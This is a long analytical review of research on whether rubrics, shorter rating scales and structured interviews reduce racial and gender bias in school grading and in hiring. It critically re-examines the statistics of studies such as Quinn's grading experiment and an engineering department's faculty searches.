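All three gaps on the grade-level scale are statistically significant, and none of the gaps on the rubric are. The figures can't confirm The Hechinger Report's claim that both boys got better grades with the rubric, because "at grade level" and "with some detail" are different standards and nobody knows which is harder to meet. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the rubric helped the Black author or removed an advantage the white author had.

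### Comparing the two gaps

Quinn reports a significance test for the gap on each scale, but none for the difference between the two gaps. The claim that bias fell depends on that difference, as it does with Nakamura and colleagues' redacted grant applications.

Both gaps are uncertain. A rough calculation from the published percentages, assuming two groups of equal size, gives a 95% confidence interval for the grade-level gap of about 0 to 9 points in the white author's favour. For the rubric gap, the interval runs from about 4 points in the Black author's favour to 5 points in the white author's. The rubric result is therefore compatible with no bias or with as much bias as teachers showed on the vaguer grade-level scale.

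The gap fell by 4.1 points between the two scales. Whether chance could explain this drop depends on how strongly the teachers' two ratings were correlated, because a stronger correlation makes the comparison more precise. The p-value would be about .23 if the ratings were uncorrelated and about .09 if the correlation were 0.5. It would fall below .05 only if the correlation were above roughly 0.6. The correlation might well be that high, since each teacher rated the same 22 words twice, but it can't be determined from the published percentages.

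The evidence is stronger for white teachers, whose gap fell by 7.4 points. A correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to make that drop significant. However, Quinn calls the subgroup analyses exploratory, and they also covered teachers' gender and the racial make-up of their schools. The subgroup with a large gap on the first scale probably has it partly by chance, so the gap would tend to shrink on any second measurement, even without a rubric.

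### What else the rubric changed

Suppose the gap really did shrink. The rubric differed from the grade-level scale in more than its clarity.

Teachers always used the rubric second. Those who had just rated a story by Dashawn's brother might have read it more carefully the second time, or begun to suspect that the study was about race. The order could also have hidden some of the rubric's effect, since people who have already called writing weak may want to stay consistent. Giving half of the teachers the rubric first would have tested this, but Quinn put the vague scale first so that the rubric's criteria wouldn't influence teachers' ratings on it.

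The rubric also changed what teachers judged. To decide whether a story is at grade level, a teacher has to imagine what a typical second-grader can do and then weigh spelling, handwriting, grammar and content. A biased teacher could shift the criteria by excusing misspellings from Connor's brother but penalising the same ones from Dashawn's. With the rubric, teachers judged only how well the boy recounted an event. Spelling no longer counted, so nobody could weigh it unfairly. Narrowing the criteria may be a good way to reduce bias, but a school that cares about spelling would have to add a second criterion, and Quinn's experiment doesn't show whether bias would come back with it.

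Prior commitment played no part in the result, because the teachers saw the rubric only after they had read the story and rated it once. Quinn supplied the rubric, just as the teams in Roy and colleagues' contest supplied the more successful criteria. Quinn nevertheless concludes that stereotypes seem to matter less "when specific grading criteria are established in advance", although only the researcher had established them in advance. If the rubric did reduce bias, this suggests that a clear description of what to look for can help even someone who has already formed an opinion. Showing teachers the rubric earlier might have helped more, or it might have made no difference.

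Quinn also looked for a link between grading and racial attitudes. The 675 teachers who properly completed a reaction-time test associated competence more with white students than with Black students, on average. Teachers with stronger associations did not show a larger gap on either scale. Quinn notes that the test may be a poor measure of individual attitudes and that the sample may have been too small. Still, a school could not have used these scores to identify the teachers who most needed a rubric.

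### The number of points on a scale

The grade-level scale had seven points and the rubric had four. Quinn acknowledges that this difference alone might have affected the bias, and there is good evidence that it can.

Rivera and Tilcsik (2019), in *Scaling Down Inequality*, studied a North American university that changed its student ratings of instructors from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, women had received lower ratings than men on the ten-point scale, and the change substantially narrowed that gap. They then ran an experiment in which everyone read the same lecture transcript, but the instructor's gender and the number of points on the scale were randomly varied. The gender gap was again larger with ten points than with six. Rivera and Tilcsik suggest that people associate a perfect ten with brilliance, which stereotypes attribute to men, and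 that a six out of six doesn't have the same association.

The students judged the same thing on both scales, so a change in criteria can't explain this result. The second study is also a cleaner test than Quinn's because the scales were assigned at random, while in Quinn's everybody moved from the longer scale to the shorter one.

Shorter scales also make gaps look smaller simply because they have fewer steps. A ten-point scale has nine steps, and a six-point scale has five. If students rate women lower by a tenth of the scale's range, the gap is 0.9 points on the first scale and 0.5 on the second, although their opinion hasn't changed. Researchers therefore have to compare gaps relative to the range or spread of the ratings. Quinn's percentages avoid this problem, but they would still reflect any special meaning that teachers attach to particular points on a scale.

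In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied a home services platform that switched without warning from five stars to the shortest possible scale, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their summary, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, explains that the platform used ratings to calculate pay, and that before the switch non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the switch, the researchers no longer observed a racial gap in ratings or income.

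They argue that customers now had to think about whether the work was good or bad. Customers' opinions may also have stayed the same but no longer shown up in the ratings. Murray, in an article for Rice University's business school, reports that 85% of customers already gave five stars, so the old gap between white and non-white workers' ratings must have come largely from how often the other customers took off a star or two. A customer who would have given a non-white worker four stars for a job worth five can now only give a thumbs-up. The effect on a worker's pay is the same under either explanation.

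A coarse scale is a problem for a hiring panel because the panel has to choose between people. If 20 of 60 applicants get a thumbs-up and there are five interview places, the panel still has to pick five from the 20, and any preference that the scale kept out can affect that choice. A coarse scale suits decisions where everyone who is good enough can pass.

A grading scale can also widen a gap between groups without any unfair marking. *Percent grade scale amplifies racial or ethnic inequities in introductory physics* (Paul and Webb, 2022) compared 49 university classes graded on a four-point scale with 24 graded on a percentage-like scale. Students from under-represented ethnic groups had lower course grades on both scales, but the gap was larger on the percentage-like one.

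The main cause was how low marks are averaged. A student who gets an A on one exam question and leaves another blank has about 4 and 0 on the four-point scale, which averages 2, a C. On the ten-point version of the percentage scale, the same answers earn about 9.5 and 0, which averages 4.75, well within the F range. Any group with more very low marks loses more on the percentage scale, even if instructors mark every answer fairly. Paul and Webb estimate that switching to the four-point scale could reduce the gaps by 20 to 25%. Their study is observational, but the arithmetic holds regardless and applies to any panel that averages scores.

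### A rubric that let reputation through

Few later experiments have tested whether rubrics reduce racial bias in marking. *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance in Standards-Based Grading*, a doctoral dissertation (Reibel, 2022), is one that did. It set out to check the claim, based partly on Quinn's result, that rubrics make grading fairer.

Reibel recruited 219 white educators online and gave them all the same essay, which a real student had written for an English course in 2019. The educators learned that the author was called either Jake or Jamal. Some also read a short profile of the student's earlier work, with either a positive or a negative tone. Everyone marked the essay with the same rubric, which had four levels for overall mastery and a yes-or-no judgement on each of three criteria. The average mastery scores were:

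| Profile | Jake | Jamal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.91 | 2.94 |
| Name only | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Negative | 2.45 | 2.40 |

The name made no significant difference, but educators using the rubric scored the same essay half a point higher, about 0.65 standard deviations, when the profile described a strong student than when it described a weak one.

Reibel found no racial gap, but this isn't evidence that the rubric reduced bias, because no group graded without one. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a bias like the one in Quinn's study. Quinn's 4.7-point gap is roughly 0.13 standard deviations, and an experiment with about 110 people per name would miss a gap that size more than four times out of five.

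A positive profile, compared with a negative one, multiplied the odds of getting credit by about 1.8 for the thesis criterion, 2.0 for evidence and 3.5 for "sophistication". Readers can fairly easily check whether an essay has a thesis, but sophistication is much more a matter of impression, so it makes sense that reputation would affect it most. The differences between the three figures could be due to chance, but the pattern supports the idea that a rubric limits bias only as far as its criteria describe things that a reader can find in the text. A panel that scores applicants on "excellence" or "potential" probably gets little of this protection from its rubric.

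### Whether teachers mark minority students down

In Quinn's experiment, teachers showed a bias against Black students that a rubric could remove, but teachers outside experiments don't always show that bias. Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) note in *Discrimination in Grading?* that experiments typically find harsher marking of minority students, but that comparisons of real grades with blindly marked tests give mixed results.

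Their own data cover more than 80,000 German schoolchildren in each of two subjects. Students from immigrant families did worse than others on anonymous tests, but the gap was smaller in their teachers' grades, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in maths. About half of this reduction arose because these students were more often in classes or schools with lenient grading. The rest may be because individual teachers graded them generously, though teachers also grade speaking in class, which the tests didn't measure.

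Zhu's *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers' Evaluations of Student Achievement* found that teachers in the United States rated Black students higher than white students with the same test results, after correcting for measurement error in the tests. The correction matters because a single test score is partly luck. If one group has a lower average, its members who reach a given score are more likely to have scored above their usual level, and a teacher who knows their usual work will rate them lower without being biased. Studies that don't correct for this can mistake accurate ratings for discrimination. Zhu adds that the tests may be biased against Black students, in which case the teachers' higher ratings could be accurate.

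These studies can't isolate bias as well as an experiment in which everyone marks the same story. But if some teachers mark disadvantaged students generously, a rubric that made them apply one standard to everyone would reduce bias but widen the gap in average grades. A school that judged its new rubric by that gap would conclude that the rubric had made grading less fair.

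## Structured interviews

In a structured interview, an employer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a set scale. Uhlmann and Cohen compared their result with the research on such interviews, which is much older and larger than the research on prior commitment. But deciding on the criteria early is only one of many things that a structured interview changes.

### What the employer settles in advance

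Suppose a company needs a shop manager. It first studies the job and finds that dealing with angry customers is a large part of it. It then writes a question about a time when the candidate dealt with an angry customer, and describes the answers that earn each score, from 1 for blaming the customer to 5 for finding and fixing the cause of the complaint. The interviewers ask every candidate this question, score the answer separately from the candidate's other answers, and average all the scores at the end.

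*The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) uses a list of 15 components, including the five in this example, and counts how often each appeared in 104 interviews from research published between 1997 and 2010.

| Component | What it involves | Settled before meeting candidates? | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job analysis | Studying the job to find out which tasks and skills matter | Yes | 71% |
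| Same questions | Asking every candidate the same things | Yes | 74% |
| Anchored scales | Describing what earns each score | Yes | 66% |
| Separate scoring | Scoring each answer or quality by itself | The procedure, but not the scores | 71% |
| Combination by rule | Calculating the result by a formula | The formula, but not the result | 11% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, so the panel gets evidence from everyone on every criterion. A rubric for written applications can't ensure this, because applicants decide what to put in a CV, and a panel may have plenty of evidence about one person's leadership and none about another's. Set questions also prevent an interviewer from sparing a favourite the hard ones.

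The last row matters most for how far the criteria bind the decision. The average interview had about six of the 15 components, and only one in nine combined the scores by a formula. Levashina and colleagues warn that articles may not mention every component of an interview. But if the descriptions are roughly complete, most of the "structured" interviews in this research let interviewers weigh the scores as they liked, as NIH reviewers did.

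Interviewers can also get around the structure through follow-up questions and small talk. They can use follow-up questions to help a favoured candidate improve a weak answer, and only 27% of the interviews limited such questions. Levashina and colleagues cite a study in which the impressions interviewers formed during small talk before the first question were related to their later ratings and to job offers.

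### Experiments on pregnancy, weight and disability

The cleanest evidence on bias comes from experiments in which people judge a recorded interview. In *The Effects of the Structured Interview On Reducing Biases*, Bragger, Kutcher and colleagues (2002) showed participants a video of a candidate interviewing to be either a high school teacher or a sales representative. The candidate was either pregnant or not, and the interview was either structured or unstructured. Participants were biased against the pregnant candidates overall, but the results suggested that the structured interview reduced this bias.

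Two of the same researchers, Kutcher and Bragger, then studied body weight in *Selection Interviews of Overweight Job Applicants* (2004). In their first experiment, 133 participants rated a candidate who was either overweight or of average weight, in a structured or an unstructured interview. Participants rated the overweight candidate lower, but structure seemed to reduce the difference.

Kutcher and Bragger's second experiment, with 137 participants, is more useful for judging prior commitment because it added a mildly structured interview. According to Levashina and colleagues, structuring both the questions and the scoring eliminated the bias, while structuring only the questions reduced it. If that is right, the scoring scale reduces bias beyond what structured questions achieve. Kutcher and Bragger themselves, however, call the results for the mildly structured interview mixed.

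These samples are too small to detect small differences in bias. If the groups were equal in size, about 33 people saw each version of the video in the first experiment and about 23 in the second. By the same rough calculation as for the police chief experiment, the first experiment could reliably detect only a change in bias of about one standard deviation, and the second could reliably separate two levels of structure only if their effects differed by about 1.2 standard deviations. With 23 people per version, a bias that appears "eliminated" could easily still be half its original size.

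The participants also watched interviews rather than conducting them, and the structured and unstructured interviews followed different scripts. Viewers of the structured version may have learned more about how the candidate would do the job. People tend to rely less on stereotypes when they know more about a person, so the bias could have fallen for that reason even if nobody had shifted their criteria.

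Structure can also reduce a bias in favour of a disadvantaged group. In *The Structured Interview* (Brecher, Bragger and Kutcher, 2006), people who judged an unstructured interview rated disabled candidates higher than equally qualified candidates without a disability. A structured interview reduced this leniency. Structure, like prior commitment, could therefore lower the scores of the group an employer hopes to help.

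### Choosing between Swedish and immigrant applicants

*Tools for fairness* (Wolgast, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) tested a structured way of choosing among written applications, and part of the procedure resembles committing to criteria in advance. Swedish students read 12 résumés for a sales manager job and picked the best four applicants. Photographs showed that eight applicants were Swedish and four came from the Middle East.

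In the first experiment, half of the 249 students used a set of tools. Before seeing any applicant, they rated how important various tasks and skills were for the job to produce a list of criteria. They then scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on those criteria, and the computer showed each applicant's average. The other students read the same job description but had no tools. Both groups were free to make their own final choice.

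The four immigrants had the strongest résumés for some students and the weakest for others. The table shows the share of chosen applicants who were immigrants, calculated from the published averages assuming equal groups.

| | Immigrants weakest | Immigrants strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 37% | 46% |
| With tools | 19% | 49% |
| Perfect choices | 0% | 100% |

The tools made students much less likely to choose immigrants with weak résumés, but hardly more likely to choose immigrants with strong ones. Wolgast and colleagues had predicted an effect in both cases.

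These percentages mix bias with noise, because a student who can't tell a strong résumé from a weak one will also pick too few of the best applicants. The quality of the chosen résumés is a better measure. Both versions had four strong, four average and four weak résumés, so an unbiased student should have chosen equally good ones in both. But when the immigrants held the best résumés, the students passed over some of them for weaker Swedish applicants. The résumés they chose averaged 3.12 in that version and 3.29 in the other, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

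The tools raised the average quality from 3.09 to 3.31. The increase was the same whether the best résumés belonged to Swedes or to immigrants, which left the difference between the two versions unchanged. So in this experiment structure reduced noise but had no detectable effect on bias.

Wolgast and colleagues suspected that the students hadn't tried hard enough. In a second experiment, they warned 104 new students that anyone careless would have to repeat the whole task. Students who used the tools gave immigrants about 2.2 of the four places on average (56%), compared with 1.8 (46%) for students without them (p = .006). But the immigrants always had the best résumés in this experiment, so better judgement alone would have increased their share. Without a version in which Swedes had the best résumés, the experiment can't show whether favouritism also fell.

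Students with the tools spent nearly twice as long on each résumé in both experiments, which could explain much of their better judgement. The tools also combine early criteria with separate scores and a calculated average.

The students' choices only loosely followed their own scores. The correlation between an applicant's score and being chosen was only 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second. Some students evidently scored the applicants and then chose on other grounds.

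### Score gaps in real interviews

Field studies have far more participants, but they usually compare average scores between groups rather than measure bias. In 1998 the psychologists Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth pooled 31 studies of interviews. According to Levashina and colleagues, they found that white applicants scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than both Black and Hispanic applicants. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in highly structured interviews and 0.32 in interviews with little structure.

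If an employer passes the top 20% of white applicants and scores follow a bell curve, about 12% of Black applicants would pass with a gap of 0.32, and about 14% with a gap of 0.23. This improvement is modest, and it may not come from fairer interviewers.

An average gap in scores between groups can include real differences in what the interview measures as well as bias. Groups that have had unequal schooling or work experience may differ in this way. An unbiased interviewer would then record a gap, while one who favoured the disadvantaged group could record none. Brecher and colleagues could call the higher scores of disabled candidates a bias only because the candidates were equally qualified. In the studies that Huffcutt and Roth pooled, there was generally no guarantee that the groups were equally qualified.

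Changing the structure of an interview also tends to change what it measures. According to *Personnel Selection*, course notes from Portland State University, a later review by Huffcutt and colleagues found that interviews with little structure focus more on general mental ability, education, training and physical attributes. If two groups differ more in education than in how they handle customers, an interview about handling customers will show a smaller gap than one about education, even if the interviewers are equally biased. Huffcutt and Roth's figures fit this. Questions about past behaviour produced a gap of 0.10 and questions about hypothetical situations a gap of 0.20, a difference as large as the one between high and low structure.

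Noise also complicates the comparison because it makes real differences look smaller. The observed gap, in standard deviations, is the real gap multiplied by the square root of the interview's reliability (the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise). If the real gap is 0.40, the observed gap is 0.28 when reliability is 0.5 and 0.36 when reliability is 0.8. Structured interviews are more reliable, so structure could widen the observed gap while making the interviewers fairer.

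Levashina and colleagues also pooled studies of structured interviews alone. In 11 studies from before 1996, minority applicants or women scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than others. In 10 later studies there was almost no difference (0.02 in favour of minorities, women and people with disabilities). The two sets of interviews had similar numbers of structural components, so the amount of structure doesn't explain the change. Attitudes may have changed, as they may have between the police chief experiment and its replication, or the later employers may have attracted different applicants.

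The later result rests on less evidence than it seems to. Its three field studies have a combined sample of 120,841, but most of these are probably ratings, not people. McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion (2010), in *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?*, analysed 119,586 ratings of 19,931 applicants, and Campion was also on Levashina's team, so this is probably one of the three studies. Levashina and colleagues limited the weight of large studies, so it can't have dominated their average.

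### Interviewers and candidates of the same race or sex

McCarthy and colleagues came closer to measuring bias by asking whether interviewers give higher scores to people of their own race or sex, which is called a similarity effect. If white and Black interviewers judge the same applicants by the same standard, the gap between white and Black applicants' scores should be the same for both groups of interviewers. A real difference in skill can't produce a similarity effect, as long as interviewers don't choose whom they interview. The method would miss a bias that all interviewers share, for instance if women and men both underrated women.

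McCarthy and colleagues studied applicants for professional jobs at a US government agency, which randomly assigned each applicant to two of its 207 interviewers. The interviews had all 15 components of structure. The interviewers had two days of training, asked questions based on a job analysis, and scored the answers on seven-point scales with a description for each level. A formula gave every score the same weight. The researchers found that similarity in race or sex between interviewer and applicant had no meaningful effect on scores, and they call their findings "unequivocal".

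The averages they publish are harder to reconcile with that word. In the part of the interview about applicants' experience, white applicants averaged 5.14 from both white and Black interviewers. Black applicants averaged 5.31 from white interviewers and 5.57 from Black ones. That 0.26-point difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and the other two parts of the interview show a similar pattern. In McCarthy and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for two interviewers scoring the same person, the effect is close to zero.

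The averages include only 273 ratings of Black applicants by Black interviewers, so some of the difference may be due to chance. It may also mostly reflect which applicants those interviewers happened to meet, as the model's estimates imply. If a Black interviewer's presence led both members of a pair to score a Black applicant higher, a comparison within pairs would miss it, but McCarthy and colleagues report that the make-up of the pair didn't matter either. The study makes a large similarity effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

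Black applicants also scored higher than white applicants on average, by between 0.17 and 0.35 standard deviations in the three parts. This is the reverse of the gap Huffcutt and Roth found, but it doesn't show that the interviewers favoured Black applicants. If an earlier test had screened out more Black applicants than white ones, for example, the Black applicants who reached the interview would have been an unusually strong group.

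The agency didn't use unstructured interviews, so McCarthy and colleagues couldn't compare the two kinds. They describe earlier studies that found no similarity effect even in unstructured interviews, and others that found small or moderate effects in structured ones. The interviews at this agency may therefore have shown no clear effect because they were structured, or because the effect would have been small or absent anyway.

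### Predicting performance is a separate question

The best-established advantage of structured interviews is that they predict job performance. Researchers measure this with predictive validity, the correlation between interview scores and later performance, which is 0 for a useless interview and 1 for a perfect one.

In 1998 a widely cited summary put the validity of structured interviews at 0.51 and unstructured ones at 0.38. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that such figures were considerably too high for many selection methods. Employers hire mainly people who do well in selection, so those whose performance researchers can measure tend to have similar scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Earlier reviews corrected for this, but applied the same large correction to studies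 of existing employees, where the problem is usually small.

The revised validity estimates are 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews now have the highest average validity of the methods compared, ahead of tests of job knowledge and mental ability, but their validity varies a lot between settings. In the follow-up article *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate that it is above 0.18 in about nine settings out of ten, so a poor structured interview may predict no better than an average unstructured one.

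These figures are very weak evidence about bias. An interview might have a validity of 0.42, with women and men doing equally well both in the interview and later in the job. If half of the candidates were women and the interviewers began marking every woman down by 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the preference for attractive applicants in Roy and colleagues' contest, the validity would fall only to about 0.415. No employer would notice the difference, but women would miss out on many jobs they would otherwise have got.

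Bias can raise an interview's measured validity. Studies usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, so if supervisors underrate women, an interview that also underrates them will predict those ratings better.

Sackett and colleagues list validity and the average gap between Black and white applicants separately, and tests with similar validity can have very different gaps. Work sample tests, in which applicants do part of the job, have a validity of 0.33 and a gap of 0.67, while integrity tests have a validity of 0.31 and a gap of 0.10. Neither gap shows whether the test is biased. To find out, an employer would have to check whether Black and white employees with the same score perform equally well on the job, using an unbiased measure of performance.

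The article lists gaps of 0.23 for structured interviews and 0.32 for unstructured ones. These match Huffcutt and Roth's 1998 figures, so they are probably the same evidence rather than new confirmation that structure narrows the gap.

### How much of this supports early criteria

An employer who wants to ask every candidate the same questions has to choose them before the first interview. Structured interviews therefore require settling at least some criteria early, whether or not the timing itself reduces bias. A panel reading written applications doesn't have this practical reason to commit in advance, because it could write its rubric after the first ten files and still score everyone by it.

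It is much less clear whether the timing itself helps. In 2014, Levashina and colleagues still listed as an open question which components most reduce differences between groups. Kutcher and Bragger's second experiment tested the scoring separately from the questions, but did not compare an early scale with a late one. Wolgast and colleagues had students rate the criteria first, but always combined this step with the other tools.

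Levashina and colleagues offer one clue about timing, though it concerns when interviewers score answers, not when they set the criteria. In the studies from before 1996, interviewers more often rated candidates at the end of the interview instead of after each question. Scoring each answer immediately might stop a general impression from influencing every score. But this was one of several comparisons they made after seeing the results, with only 21 studies. McCarthy and colleagues' interviewers also rated the answers to the hypothetical questions at the end, and McCarthy and colleagues found no similarity effect in that part either.

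Recent reviews support structure in general more strongly. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (Merla, Gabbert and Scott, 2025) examined 38 published studies of attempts to reduce bias in hiring, medicine, education and criminal justice. Eight of the attempts added structure to the decision, and Merla and colleagues judged seven of them effective. Only 7 of 18 attempts to change the decision-makers themselves had a strong effect.

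Not all seven successes are strong evidence for early criteria. Going by their descriptions, one is the police chief experiment, whose underlying bias failed to replicate, and another is Quinn's grading study, in which teachers saw the rubric only after reading the story. The evidence on structured interviews seems to be Bragger and colleagues' experiment on pregnancy. Three more studies tested longer shortlists, a method unrelated to criteria. The longer shortlists included more women but didn't change who was finally selected.

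Merla and colleagues also left out dissertations and other unpublished work, which are more likely to report no effect. Only two of the 38 studies showed a strong effect among professionals doing their actual jobs. One tested a set procedure for managing labour in childbirth and the other tested a training programme for police officers, so neither was about hiring.

Recorded interviews would make the effect of timing fairly easy to test. Everyone would watch the same structured interview and score it on the same scale, but half would receive the criteria and scale before the video and half after it. Within each group, half would see a visibly pregnant candidate. The sample size calculated for the police chief experiment applies here too, so a reliable test would need about 1,400 viewers, ten times as many as in either of Kutcher and Bragger's experiments.

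## Rubrics in one engineering department

In most experiments on rubrics, people judge short, invented applications for posts that don't exist. In *Can rubrics combat gender bias in faculty hiring?*, Blair-Loy and colleagues instead studied four years of real faculty searches in an engineering department at a highly ranked American research university. The department agreed on its criteria in advance, but its professors still gave women lower research scores than they gave men who had published as many articles.

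### The rubric and the meeting

The researchers worked with the department to adapt a template from the University of Michigan. Evaluators rated each candidate on research productivity, research impact, teaching ability, contributions to diversity, potential for collaboration, and overall impression. They chose from five labels, ranging from "poor" to "excellent", and could add comments. The researchers then converted the labels to scores from 0 to 4.

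The form didn't describe what earned each score. For research productivity, the only instruction was to rank the candidate on the evidence. The form also set no weights for the criteria, so evaluators rated their overall impression directly. The department had committed to a list of criteria, but each professor still decided what counted as excellent productivity and how much it mattered.

The department used the rubric only after a recruitment committee had chosen the semifinalists, 32 women and 30 men over the four years. Professors across the department read the semifinalists' written applications and filled in the rubric form. Each candidate received scores from between 6 and 21 people, 13.5 on average.

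When the professors met to decide whom to interview, a colleague first summarised the scores and comments without saying who had given them, and left out anything inaccurate or off-topic. This was meant to stop the first speaker, often a senior man, from having too much influence on the discussion. In a later survey, 15 professors compared these meetings with earlier ones. Ten thought the summary had reduced the first speaker's influence, and five saw no effect.

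### One woman in nine hires, then three in nine

The department hired eight men and one woman in the eight years before the rubric, and six men and three women in the four years with it.

This difference could easily be due to chance. If someone divided the 18 people at random into two groups of nine, the later group would include at least three of the four women 29% of the time. Even if rubrics did raise women's share of hires from one in nine to three in nine, a study would need about 50 hires with rubrics and 50 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

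Without a comparison department, nobody can tell how many women this one would have hired anyway. Women's share of assistant professors in American engineering rose from 17.8% in 2004 to 25% in 2018, according to ASEE Prism, a magazine for engineering educators. LaBerge, Wapman and colleagues (2024), in *Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty*, found that women's share of faculty rose in 106 of 111 American academic fields between 2011 and 2020, mostly through hiring. If each of nine hires had a 25% chance of being a woman, a department would hire three or more women about 40% of the time.

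Near the start of the earlier period, the university also introduced equity advisers, diversity statements from applicants, and training for search committees, any of which may have taken years to affect hiring. Culpepper and White-Lewis (2023) raise this problem in their own work on rubrics, citing the engineering study as one in which rubrics were used alongside other inclusive hiring strategies. The anonymised summary was also introduced at the same time as the rubric.

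Blair-Loy and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they could not fully attribute the increase to rubrics. But Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech (2023) wrote in *Productivity metrics and hiring rubrics are warped by cultural schemas of merit* that the department's practices "ultimately led to greater likelihood of making job offers to women". The hiring figures don't support that stronger claim.

Women made up 52% of the semifinalists in these searches, although they earned only about a quarter of American engineering doctorates. Of the semifinalists, 47% of the women and 37% of the men became finalists, or 15 women and 11 men. If all nine hires came from this group, the department hired 20% of the female finalists and 55% of the male ones. Both differences could be due to chance (p is about .4 for becoming a finalist and .10 for being hired), and some women may have turned down offers. But if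 rubrics helped women reach the interviews, that advantage did not extend to hiring.

Some researchers dispute that women are at a disadvantage in faculty hiring. Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, cite data from 89 American research universities in which women were less likely than men to apply for faculty posts, but more likely to get an offer if they did. This was also true in civil and electrical engineering. They don't discuss this department, but their argument is a reason to consider what share of its applicants were women. If women made up 20% of applicants, three of the nine hires would be more than their share of applicants, though well below their share of finalists.

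### Lower scores for the same number of articles

The rubric scores are more informative than the hiring record because they cover 62 people instead of 18. The average scores were:

| Criterion | Men | Women | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity | 3.5 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Research impact | 3.3 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Teaching ability | 2.7 | 2.7 | No |
| Contributions to diversity | 2.5 | 2.8 | Yes |
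| Potential for collaboration | 2.7 | 2.8 | No |
| Overall impression | 3.1 | 3.0 | No |

These differences alone don't show bias, since the men might have had stronger research records. Blair-Loy and colleagues therefore compared each candidate's productivity score with their publications. They had predicted in their grant proposal that women would get lower research ratings than comparable men despite the rubric.

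They used regression, which estimates how much the score differs between men and women when other measured characteristics are equal. Their first model gives this formula, where "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

score = 3.35 − 0.36 × woman − 0.04 × years since PhD + 0.02 × articles

The predicted score is 3.35 − 0.20 + 0.34 = 3.49 for a man with 17 articles who finished his PhD five years ago, and 3.13 for a woman with the same record. The difference of 0.36 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.6) is what would result if about a third of the evaluators had marked her one level lower, for instance "good" instead of "excellent".

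Blair-Loy and colleagues describe the difference as an 18% penalty. They divide 0.36 by 2 because most scores fell between 2 and 4, a range of two points. As a share of the full scale, the penalty is 9%.

Adjusting for article count and seniority barely changed the gap, because men and women hardly differed on either. On average, the men had 16.8 articles and the women 16.7, and the women had finished their PhDs about half a year earlier. So the women's lower scores can't be due to publishing fewer articles, but they could be due to differences between the articles that a count doesn't capture.

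### The gap at low and high H-indices

The researchers then replaced the number of articles with the H-index. A researcher has an H-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each. Women scored 0.29 points lower on average than men with the same seniority and H-index.

The size of the gap depended on the H-index. In the model that allows for this, men's lead over women is:

gap = 0.70 − 0.04 × H-index

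The gap is 0.50 points at an H-index of 5 and 0.30 at 10. It disappears at 17.5, above which the formula predicts higher scores for women. The article's main text gives the gap's decrease as 0.01 per H-index point, but this must be a slip, because the supplement gives 0.04 and only that figure fits a gap that closes at 17.5.

In this model, a man's score rises by only about 0.01 for each point of H-index, while a woman's rises by about 0.05. It seems that evaluators assumed men were productive even if they had few citations, but wanted evidence that women were. Blair-Loy and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which evaluators held women to a higher standard of competence, particularly early in their careers.

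However, only eight candidates had an H-index of 5 or less, so the estimate at the low end is uncertain. The men's average of 3.5 was also close to the maximum of 4, which left little room for their scores to rise with their citations. When the researchers used the number of articles instead, the gap did not shrink significantly as the number rose.

A much larger study, *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern in 3,156 applications to Canada's main funder of health research. Reviewers rated applicants on four set criteria, including productivity. Out of a possible 112 points, women scored 1.6 points lower than men with the same H-index and otherwise similar applications. The gap was concentrated among applicants with a low H-index, and women with the highest H-indices scored as well as men or better.

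The Canadian gap was about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with about 0.7 in the engineering department. The difference is partly because the department's scores were averaged over more evaluators, which reduces noise and makes any gap look larger in standard deviations. Small studies also tend to overestimate effects, so the true gap in the department may well be smaller than 0.36 points.

The Canadian reviewers also had to rank their applications. Women's average rank was not significantly lower than men's, and Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that ranking may reduce bias. This evidence is weak because the margin of error on the ranks is wide enough to include a gap as large as the one in the ratings.

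### What the controls may miss

Professors don't judge productivity by counting articles. Blair-Loy and colleagues report that many of the written comments were about the quality and impact of publications or the order of authors. In many fields the first author does most of the work, so ten first-author papers suggest more productivity than ten on which the candidate was one of several helpers. The regression doesn't account for authorship order, the journal, or the candidate's field within engineering.

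An unmeasured difference would have to be fairly large to explain the whole gap. If evaluators added 0.1 points for each first-author paper, for example, the men would need three or four more such papers than the women, out of about 17 articles each. This is possible, but a smaller difference would explain only part of the gap.

The men had more citations relative to their number of articles, with an average H-index of 14.0 compared with 10.9 for the women. Perhaps they had published in better journals or in fields where people cite each other more. The researchers didn't include number of articles and H-index in the same model, or adjust for which of the four searches a candidate had entered. If more women applied in a search where evaluators marked harshly, the harshness would appear in the regression as gender bias.

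The way the recruitment committee chose the semifinalists could also create a gap. If it made a special effort to include women, it may have accepted some whose records were weaker in ways that an article count doesn't measure. If it demanded more of women, the women on the list would be stronger than the men and the regression would understate the bias.

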